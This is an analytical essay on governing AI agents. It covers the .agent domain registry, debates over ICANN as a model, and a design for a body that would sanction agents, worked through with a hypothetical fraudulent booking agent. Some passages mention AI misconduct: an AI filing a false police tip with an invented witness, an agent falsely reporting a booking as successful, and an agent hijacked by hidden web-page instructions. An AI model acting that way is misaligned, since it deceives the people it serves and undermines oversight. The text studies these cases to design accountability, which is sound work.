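The Agent Community's central promise is that someone identifiable will have accepted responsibility for the agents operating under each name. Anyone dealing with such an agent could check this. The operator's identity could stay private until there was a good reason to reveal it, as in the proposal for agent licence plates. The group does not plan to verify every operator itself and would rely partly on partners and existing credentials, so the promise would depend on how carefully those partners and the credential issuers checked operators.

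Nemethi filed the registration policies as proposed contract text, so ICANN could treat a violation as a breach of the registry's contract. A registry that only announced such a policy on its website could drop it if sales were disappointing.

The applicant brands itself as a community but is legally a company. Agent Community's *Contact* page identifies it as Open Agent Registry, Inc., a Delaware corporation. Delaware corporations can be for-profit or non-profit, so this alone does not show which it is. The Agent Community anticipates objections to its being a company and replies that what matters is "whether anyone can take the keys away". It promises verified members a voice in how the domain is run, with a two-person project having the same standing as a large laboratory.

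That is a good test, but members can have a voice in decisions without the power to remove the people who make them. ICANN's Board found a similar weakness in the council promised during the attempted sale of .org. The Agent Community would be more convincing if its members could replace the company's directors or move the registry to another operator.

### Complaints that nobody would judge

The company adopted Open Agent Registry's *agent DNS Abuse Policy* (2026) the day before submitting its application. The policy covers the same five harms as ICANN's contracts. The registry promises to acknowledge a report within two business days, assess the evidence, choose a proportionate measure and normally tell the reporter what it did. It would also tell a registrant what it had done to her domain name and why, and let her appeal. Many registrants have no such right today.

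The registry refers all other complaints elsewhere and will not "assess or adjudicate the content of any registrant's services or speech". The table shows how this would apply to some possible complaints about agents with .agent names.

| Complaint | Who would deal with it |
|---|---|
| The agent's website imitates a bank's login page | The registry |
| The agent's name copies a bank's trademark | A UDRP or URS panel |
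| The operator's contact details are wrong | The registrar |
| The agent sent the police a false tip | No one at the registry |
| The agent took deposits for flats that do not exist | No one at the registry, unless it also used phishing or another listed abuse |
| The agent bought something its user had not approved | No one at the registry |

The company suggests taking complaints about unlawful or objectionable content to the hosting provider, the website operator or the relevant authority. The website operator may well run the agent, so the victim could end up complaining to the accused. The policy has no channel for reporting a harmful act that involves neither content nor a name dispute, such as an unauthorised purchase.

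This restraint is sensible. A registry can suspend a name, but it cannot refund a deposit or correct a police file. Its staff would need very different skills to judge medical advice, price fixing and false tips. If the registry tried, governments and companies would soon ask it to remove agents that expressed opinions they disliked.

But an agent's conduct often consists of words. Claude's tip to the police was both text and a false report. A registry that declines to judge any registrant's services will therefore decline to judge most of what agents do wrong. Under the registry's promise, the police would have learned whom to contact, but they would still have had to go to court or persuade the operator to act.

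The registration policies could fill part of this gap, for example by letting the registry remove an operator that lied about its identity or refused to answer a complaint. The registry could make either decision without judging the content of an agent's messages. The registry could also require every operator to accept outside arbitration, as ICANN's registrars already do for trademark disputes.

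Dyson wants the registry to go further. She compares it to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which makes public companies disclose information and submit to outside audits, and expects agents with .agent names to be "fairly locked-down". She also wants liability insurance to be compulsory for anyone who registers an agent. She calls the extra cost "good friction" and would trust the judgment of an insurer, which stands to lose money, more than that of a marketing firm. The abuse policy does not mention insurance.

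Compulsory insurance would make insurers judges as well, because they would investigate claims and decide whether to pay them. An operator that no insurer would cover would lose access to .agent. Insurers might deal with complaints that the registry will not, since they have to decide whether a false tip or unauthorised purchase caused a loss they cover. But they would make decisions on commercial grounds, and may drop an unusual but harmless operator because working out a fair premium would cost too much. Operators would therefore need a way to challenge a refusal.

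### Is ICANN a model for AI?

The plan for .agent assumes that ICANN's system can support at least part of the job of governing AI agents. Veterans of internet governance debated that assumption in early 2026, after Chris McElroy posed 21 questions in CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance*. One was whether AI governance could handle both technical matters and social uses, given ICANN's narrow mission.

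Charles Mok answered in CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?* that AI will have to follow a different path. In his view, ICANN grew out of unusually favourable conditions. The US government wanted to hand over control, and the engineers who built the internet were ready to create new institutions. Domain names also had to be unique, which required coordination and let ICANN collect a fee for each one. Hardly anyone wants a single AI the way people wanted a single internet, and many governments see a national AI industry as a form of independence.

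Mok still thinks AI governance should learn from ICANN's practice of sharing power and making decisions from the bottom up. He sees nothing like it in AI, where large companies and governments had control from the start and civil society has almost no say.

Sophia Bekele, whose company lost its bid for .africa, took him to be recommending ICANN as a model. In a reply on CircleID on 6 March, she argued that people who win cases against ICANN often get no useful remedy. Besides her own case, she cited a company she calls .registry, which won a review and $235,000 in fees but did not get .inc, .llc or .llp. She also described an 11-year case over .persiangulf that ended in January 2026, when it emerged that the claimant had not legally existed since 2018.

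The first case supports her argument better than the second. A company that wins a review and still cannot get its application approved may reasonably question the purpose of the review, although a flawed decision can still be right. Everyone involved in the .persiangulf case was remarkably careless, but a dissolved company could not have used a remedy.

Mok replied the next day that Bekele had misread him and that ICANN "cannot be a model for AI governance". Bekele answered by quoting a July 2024 post by Mok that called ICANN "another potential model". Mok may have changed his mind, or he may have used "model" more loosely then. They now agree that nobody should copy ICANN for AI as a whole. They differ mainly over its record, which Mok considers imperfect and Bekele considers a warning. Bekele wants a new institution with authority over conduct and a real say for poorer countries.

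In *FW*, a message to an internet governance mailing list, Pisanty (2026) adds that AI has no central point of control like the domain name system's. He thinks a multistakeholder body might still help with some problems, provided people define them narrowly and say which kind of AI they mean. Misconduct by registered agents could be one such problem, because a registry at least controls their registration.

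Dyson, who is part of the .agent campaign, takes a similar view. She finds ICANN "pretty laissez-faire" as a regulator, because it leaves each registry to settle most questions about who registrants are and what they do. But she thinks a well-run registry could use it as a "scaffold" for stricter rules. ICANN would supply the contract and the place in the root zone, and the registry would decide which operators to admit.

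This is a more modest claim than the one Mok and Bekele reject, and it is largely right about verifying operators. ICANN already lets registries such as .edu restrict who may register. It is less clear that ICANN would enforce rules about what agents do, because it is barred from regulating content and its Board is reluctant to police registries' promises. The scaffold also applies only to agents whose operators choose to use it. An operator who cannot meet the conditions for .agent can run the same agent under a .com name or without a domain name.

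## Could such a body sanction agents without capture or censorship?

The proposed .agent registry would leave others to handle most complaints about agents' conduct. A shared body could handle them if operators agreed to answer to it and the services that agents use agreed to act on its decisions. It would need leverage, meaning that services turn an agent away once the body has delisted it, or removed it from the list of agents in good standing. It would also need the competence to establish what an agent did and why, and independence from the companies and governments with a stake in the result. Finally, it would need restraint, so that it does not drift from stopping harm into policing opinions.

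### Would anyone refuse a delisted agent?

Reid and colleagues point out that nobody on the open internet has the authority to make operators join a shared identity scheme. Nobody can make a hotel or shop consult a list of sanctioned agents either, so the body's leverage depends on whether these businesses benefit from refusing the agents on it.

Suppose a hotel earns $20 from a genuine booking and loses $200 from a fraudulent one. It does better to refuse an agent if the chance of fraud is above about 9 per cent. If an agent had been delisted for payment fraud, the chance would probably be above that, and the hotel would refuse it without being obliged to. If the agent had been delisted for sending false tips to the police, the hotel would learn almost nothing about its own risk, and would lose $20 for each genuine booking it refused. The body would therefore have most leverage over services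 that would themselves bear the loss. When the harm falls on outsiders, it would need members to promise in advance to refuse every delisted agent, and some would quietly break the promise.

Payment companies could supply much of the leverage. Mastercard launched Agent Pay in Australia in January 2026. According to Reid and colleagues, it lets the merchant, its bank and the cardholder's bank each recognise that an agent made the purchase. If card networks also checked the list, a delisted agent could hardly buy or sell anything by card. This would not affect an agent that only writes messages.

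Services also have to learn of a delisting quickly. Reid and colleagues see no reliable way to announce that a credential is invalid unless some central provider stays in touch with everyone who might check the credential. Short-lived credentials would limit the delay but work poorly for long-running agents. Delays also hurt honest operators. Blycha and colleagues note that under common law, an operator who has presented an agent as authorised may have to honour its deals with people who do not know that the authority has ended.

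### A booking agent that took the money

Suppose a travel company called Larkspur runs an agent that finds hotel rooms, takes payment and books them. Over one weekend, 40 travellers pay it $250 each. The hotels have no record of the bookings, and the agent stops answering messages. Larkspur has registered with the body and posted a $5,000 bond.

1. On Monday morning, a traveller sends the body her receipt, the agent's messages and its identifier. Staff find 11 similar complaints and check that different people paid, because a competitor could invent a dozen travellers.
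2. Within an hour, staff order Larkspur to preserve its logs, including the agent's instructions and everything it read. They ask the host, the model's developer and the payment company to do the same, but cannot compel companies that are not members.
3. At noon, a duty officer suspends the agent's ability to take payments for 72 hours. The agent can still change or cancel existing bookings. The payment company holds any money it has not yet paid out.
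4. On Wednesday, three panelists who had no part in the suspension hear from Larkspur, which has seen the evidence. They decide whether to extend the suspension, and rule on the case the following week.
5. The panel publishes its decision and imposes a sanction that fits the cause.
6. Larkspur has 14 days to appeal to three other panelists. It can also go to court.

The suspension covers only payments because a traveller already at the airport may need the agent to change a valid booking. Blycha and colleagues similarly propose limiting what an agent may do when shutting it down completely would cause significant loss.

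The hotels' records prove that there were no bookings, and the agent's messages prove that it told travellers there were. The panel needs Larkspur's logs to find out why it did so.

| | Fraudulent operator | Model error | Hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the records show | Larkspur told the agent to send false confirmations, and the owner withdrew the money | The hotels' booking system returned an error, the agent reported success, and Larkspur still has the money | Hidden text on a web page told the agent to send payments to a stranger's account |
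| Emergency measure | Suspend all of Larkspur's agents | Suspend payments | Suspend payments and warn other operators about the page |
| Sanction | Expel the operator, give the bond to the travellers and inform the police | Order refunds and a repair, then limit the agent to $1,000 a day for 30 days | None, but Larkspur must close the vulnerability before payments resume |
| If it happens again | The operator is already out | A 30-day suspension, then expulsion | A penalty if Larkspur left a known vulnerability open |

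If Larkspur is a fraud, the bond gives each traveller $125, and the rest has to come from card refunds or a court. If the model made a mistake, everyone can get a full refund that week. The hijacking is the most awkward case for the travellers, because Larkspur is a victim too and does not have their money. The registration contract could settle this by requiring operators to refund any booking that was never made, whatever the cause.

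A dishonest owner could plant the hidden text himself and claim that someone had hijacked his agent. The path of the money is harder to fake, but a private body cannot force a foreign bank to identify an account holder. If the panel cannot tell whether the agent was hijacked, it could order refunds and a repair, impose the spending limit and keep the case on file. The panel should be less willing to believe an operator that deleted its logs after being ordered to preserve them.

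Good records would make many of these decisions easier. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, ran a simulated town in which AI agents could rob, threaten and report one another. The system could prove 21 of 50 reports when it relied on witnesses, and 36 of 39 when it could check a signed record of every action. The other three reports matched no crime. The researchers helped design the record system they were testing, although they registered their hypotheses in advance and published their data. The task was also easier than that of Larkspur's panel, because the system only had to establish which action an agent took. The record could not show whether a message misled anyone.

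### Why the first penalty is often small

Refunds and a spending limit may look too lenient to deter anyone. In *Design Principles of Robust Property Rights Institutions*, Elinor Ostrom recalls being puzzled by similar leniency in communities that had managed fisheries, forests and irrigation systems for generations. Many began with a penalty far too low to outweigh the gain from cheating, and raised it for repeated or serious offences.

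She argues that the first penalty works mainly as information. Someone may break a rule by mistake or because of a temporary difficulty. A small penalty shows them that others noticed and would probably notice again, but still trust them. It also reassures everyone else that cheating gets noticed. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a design for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, applies the idea to software. Its penalties start with a warning, then rise to slower access, lost privileges, and finally a ban. It quarantines an agent with a bug instead of punishing it at once.

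The evidence for graduated sanctions is reasonable but not overwhelming. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) found 36 cases with enough information to test the principle. In 25 of them, the community either had graduated sanctions and succeeded or lacked them and failed. The other 11 showed the opposite pattern. *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources* (van Klingeren and Buskens, 2024) found that graduated penalties worked better in the long term than strict ones in a laboratory game about a shared resource.

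De Moor, Farjam and colleagues (2021) are more sceptical in *Taking sanctioning seriously*. They studied the written rules of 24 commons in the Netherlands, England and Spain, each of which had lasted at least 180 years. Users who governed themselves relied less on sanctions of any kind, and kept graduated ones mainly for immediate threats to the resource. De Moor and colleagues draw attention to differentiated sanctions, which vary for the same breach according to the circumstances or the offender. The three outcomes for Larkspur are differentiated, and only the penalties for repetition are graduated.

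Ostrom's farmers also could not come back under a new name, but agents can, because they lack what *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) calls "identity friction". The body should therefore keep one tally of offences for each operator, covering all its agents.

Another disagreement is whether to penalise the agent at all. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that the law must sanction the AI that misbehaved, because a competent agent will refrain from misbehaving if a sanction would impede its goals. In the simulated town, one agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions in the study of reporting, and a sanctioned agent typically committed another crime within an hour of game time. The agent sanctioned 54 times was instructed to create conflict, so the sanctions may not have impeded its goal. Every agent also ran on a version of Grok, so other models may respond differently. Still, a body would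 be unwise to rely on punishment to deter agents. It can instead change what the agent is able to do, or make the operator pay.

A small first penalty is also the wrong response to deliberate fraud. In the simulation, one common crime gained the offender 80 points and a proven report took away 210, but victims and witnesses reported only about a third of crimes. Even if every report were proven, the expected penalty would be about 69 points, less than the offender gained. A body that learned of only a third of frauds and began with a warning would deter fraudsters even less, so Larkspur should be expelled immediately if its owner planned the theft.

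### A detector and a million agents

Larkspur's customers complained, but many victims will not, so the body could also use an automatic detector to look for harmful agents. Suppose there are a million agents, 1 per cent of them harmful, and the detector catches 95 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
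| Harmless | 19,800 | 970,200 | 990,000 |
| Total | 29,300 | 970,700 | 1,000,000 |

Only 32 per cent of the flags are correct. The detector is good at recognising both kinds of agent, but there are 99 harmless agents for every harmful one, so a small error rate among the harmless agents produces most of the flags. If the body automatically suspended every flagged agent, it would suspend 19,800 harmless agents to stop 9,500 harmful ones.

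A short suspension could still be worthwhile if a harmful agent would otherwise do more than about twice as much damage in that time as an honest operator would lose by being suspended. That might be true of agents that empty bank accounts, but it would not be true of agents that send too many messages. To make 95 per cent of its suspensions correct without missing more harmful agents, the body would need to cut false flags from 19,800 to 500, an error rate of about one in 2,000.

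The detector's flags would become less reliable if the body succeeded. If it drove out nine tenths of the harmful agents and the total number of agents stayed at a million, the same detector would produce 950 correct flags and 19,980 wrong ones, so fewer than one flag in 20 would be right. Staff who remembered the early results might trust the detector too much.

Reviewing the flags first would be slow. At half an hour each, 29,300 flags would take 14,650 hours, about a year's work for nine people. If the detector ran monthly and flagged as many new agents each time, the body would need about 110 people. A proper hearing, with logs and a reply from the operator, might take ten hours, which would require 20 times as many people.

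A second test could reduce the load. If it confirmed 90 per cent of the harmful agents already flagged and only 5 per cent of the harmless ones, 8,550 correct flags and 990 wrong ones would remain, so about 90 per cent would be right. But it would miss 950 harmful agents that the first test had caught. The calculation also assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes. If both react to anything unusual, both will flag the same honest newcomer. Complaints from a dozen unrelated customers are better as a second test, because they come from people who lost money and do not depend on the detector.

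Blycha and colleagues cite an automated system used by the state of Michigan that wrongly found many unemployment claimants guilty of fraud between 2013 and 2015. The resulting lawsuit settled for $20 million in 2022, seven years after the last of those decisions. The body should use a detector mainly to decide which agents its staff look at first. If it lets software suspend an agent on its own, the suspension should cover only the dangerous function and end within hours unless a person renews it.

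### A closed list of harms

The body could sanction only conduct on a closed list, such as taking payment without delivering, breaking into computers, impersonating a person or company, and spreading malware. ICANN's definition of DNS abuse is also a closed list. If a minister asked the body to delist an agent that criticised him, it could refuse because criticism is not on the list.

But like ICANN's list, it would miss harms its drafters did not foresee. Blycha and colleagues describe the same weakness in rules written in advance for a single agent. An agent could stay within its spending limit, deal only with approved companies and still mislead customers about prices. An open standard such as "serious harm" would cover that agent, but a powerful complainant could also use it against almost anything they disliked.

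A workable compromise is to let the body add a harm to the list temporarily. It could order agents to stop the newly listed conduct, but not punish anyone for what they did before the addition. The entry would lapse after six months unless the rule-makers adopted it after public comment. This would leave some victims without a remedy for the first few months. It would also give pressure groups repeated chances to get something listed, so the body should need evidence of actual victims before it uses this power.

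### When the agent's conduct is speech

A closed list does not rule out censorship of agents that publish, research or campaign, because nearly all their work consists of words. Suppose an agent collects pollution figures from a chemical company's website and publishes a critical report. The company complains about unauthorised access, excessive traffic and false statements. The first two complaints are about conduct, but the company may care only about the third. Another agent might write personal letters to 100,000 voters. A limit on bulk messages would restrain spammers, but it would also restrain a poor candidate, while a rich one could still buy television time.

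People who want the body to act can reply that it could recognise much harmful conduct without judging opinions. To check for bias, the panel could ask whether it would decide the same way if the message had argued the opposite. An agent that runs 500 fake accounts breaks a rule against impersonation whichever party it supports. The panel could also rule against Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police without weighing any opinion, because Claude invented a witness.

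The test fails in some important cases. Researchers sometimes pose as tenants with different names to find out whether landlords discriminate, and an agent could do this thousands of times. Lying about who it is counts as conduct, so a rule against impersonation would stop the agent whatever its results showed. Landlords would have a strong motive to complain. An exception for public-interest research would protect the study, but the panel would then have to decide which research deserves protection.

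The best protection is probably to restrict only the activity that broke the rules. If the pollution agent overloads a website, the panel can limit how often it visits that site and leave its report online. If a campaign's agent takes donations dishonestly, the panel can cut off its access to payments but let it keep writing. The body should leave complaints that a statement is false or defamatory to courts. Some harmful lies would then stay up for months, but a private panel that removed them would soon be settling political arguments.

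### Who would want to control it

Large developers could press for bonds, audits and logging standards that a two-person company could not afford. Blycha and colleagues, who are promoting a system of their own, warn that incumbents are likely to benefit if governments leave legal infrastructure for agents to the market. But developers understand why their models fail and often hold the logs, so a body that excluded them would struggle to distinguish an error from a hijacking.

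Governments can compel evidence, and they represent people who never joined the body, such as Larkspur's customers. But they could also privately ask the body to remove an agent that embarrassed them, instead of passing a law. Incumbent registries know how to keep a list and suspend an entry, but if they earn a fee for each agent, they have a reason to keep bad customers and to lobby for compulsory registration. ICANN's handling of the .org price caps showed that a faction can control a decision without a majority if nobody else has a vote where it is made.

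Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested what happens when an interested party keeps the records and judges the complaints. They divided ten agents among three organisations and let one organisation run the platform. When that organisation was honest, no crimes took place. They then programmed it to let its own agents commit crimes, delete the evidence and file false reports about the others. Its main offender committed 71 crimes. The platform rejected all 42 complaints from agents and upheld all 55 of its own false reports. When the other organisations had to verify each action and accusation for themselves, the same attempts to cheat led to no crimes and no false convictions.

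The researchers scripted the cheating, so the experiment cannot show how often a real host would cheat. It does show that a host that controls both the evidence and the verdict can under-enforce and over-enforce at the same time. The remedy required every other organisation to approve an action before it went ahead. A dishonest member could presumably have used this rule to block honest members' actions, but the experiment did not test that.

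### Separate jobs and separate money

Different people should therefore write the rules, bring accusations and decide cases. The details of a design can easily undo this separation. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for an economy of agents, aims to separate powers, yet its Override Panel can freeze agents, order sanctions and amend the constitution. The panel has little need to apply a rule fairly if it can change the rule after a difficult case.

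In *AgentCity*, agents with poor reputations are paid less, and the savings go to the common treasury. A body funded this way would gain by giving agents poor reputations, so fines and forfeited bonds should go to victims instead. Operators, relying services, insurers and governments could share the running costs, with no single funder contributing more than perhaps 15 per cent and budgets fixed for several years. Mixed funding reduces the danger from one funder threatening to leave, but it offers less protection if all the large funders want the same thing, such as expensive entry requirements.

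Experimental evidence supports separating private enforcers' pay from the parties they judge. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) studied Indian factories in the state of Gujarat. The factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck their readings. The auditors became more truthful, and those factories polluted less. Because the changes were made together, the study doesn't show how much each one helped. The result may also apply less well to AI agents, whose conduct is harder to judge than emissions are to measure.

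Cox and colleagues found even stronger support for the related principle that monitors should be accountable to the users of the resource, with evidence favouring it in 35 of 38 cases. But farmers who share a canal are both possible offenders and possible victims, while operators of agents are mainly possible offenders. A body accountable only to its members would technically satisfy Ostrom's principle but leave out most of the people it was supposed to protect. Consumer groups and relying services need enough votes to block a rule, and the body may have to pay them to attend.

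Published decisions would let outsiders check whether small operators received harsher penalties than large developers for the same breach. The body should also publish the cases it declined and pay an outside reviewer to decide a random sample again. Sunset clauses, which end a power on a fixed date unless someone renews it, suit emergency powers and temporary additions to the list of harms. They are riskier for the body as a whole, because a developer that had just lost a case could spend the final year lobbying against renewal. Existing cases and the right of appeal should therefore continue even if the body's other powers expire.

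### One body or several

If there were several bodies, an operator that distrusted one could register with another, and no single group could exclude an agent from every service. Services could also choose which body's list to follow, as email providers choose among spam blocklists. A publisher delisted by a body with strict views on politics would still reach readers through services that used a different list.

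Competition can also reward the wrong behaviour. If operators choose who will judge them, the most lenient body will get the most customers. If complainants choose, as trademark owners do under the UDRP, bodies have a reason to rule for complainants. A fraudster expelled by one body could also join another.

The bodies could avoid some of this by competing on the quality of their hearings while applying the same core rules on fraud, hacking and impersonation. A neutral office would assign each case at random. The bodies would share the names of expelled operators and the reasons, but each would decide how to respond to expulsions for anything outside the core rules. This arrangement costs more than a single body, and the neutral office could also be captured, but it is still safer than giving one organisation the only list.

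Small disputes could be settled closer to where they began. Ostrom found that lasting communities often had quick, cheap local ways to settle conflicts, and that larger systems organised these local arrangements in layers. A travel marketplace could deal with one missing booking, and the shared body would step in when the same operator caused trouble in several marketplaces.

### The case for leaving it to courts and regulators

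Taking money for rooms that do not exist is already a crime. Police can arrest Larkspur's owner, a court can freeze his accounts, and both can demand records from companies that never joined the shared body. The shared body can do none of this. It would have more power over operators who care about their reputation than over the people who do the most harm.

Courts and regulators also have a better claim to decide. A legislature can give them their powers and take them away, and their decisions bind everyone. In the United States, the Constitution limits how far the government may restrict speech, but it generally does not stop private companies from agreeing to refuse an agent. If the body became powerful, it could exclude someone from much of the economy without the trial that a government would have to give them. Officials might even prefer to rely on the body for that reason. And once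 a private system exists, legislators have an excuse not to build a public one.

A public system could also act quickly in an emergency. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) suggests that a harmful AI could be temporarily quarantined at once and tried afterwards, with regular expert review and a right to challenge the process in court. A specialised government agency might run the process. The proposal concerns AI systems that might one day count as persons, but quarantine followed by a trial would suit an ordinary booking agent too.

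This is a strong case against giving a private body the final word, but a weaker one against having such a body at all. If Larkspur's 40 travellers live in nine countries, few of them will sue abroad for $250, and the police may not open a case over a combined loss of $10,000. Amazon's case against Perplexity was still undecided after ten months, with expensive lawyers on both sides. Regulators can also punish less severely than their powers allow. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that once a regulator issues guidance, firms that follow it often only have to prevent a failure from recurring. Isolated failures then rarely lead to severe penalties, and a strict duty becomes closer to one of due diligence.

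*Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2009) cites large studies of irrigation in Nepal and forests around the world that challenge the assumption that governments always protect shared resources better than users do. This is a reason to let users try, but villagers who share a forest know far more about one another than a traveller knows about Larkspur.

The shared body could handle short suspensions, refunds, repairs and the return of agents after an error or a hijacking. Courts could keep fraud, disputed speech and large claims, and hear operators' challenges to expulsions. Even this modest arrangement would need some legislation. Reid and colleagues note that it is unclear what legal protection a company would have if it halted agents across a shared system to contain a failure. Larkspur could sue the body for a weekend's lost sales, and fear of such lawsuits might stop the duty officer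 from acting on Monday. A law could protect the body from liability for good-faith suspensions of up to 72 hours, but leave it liable for longer ones imposed without a hearing.
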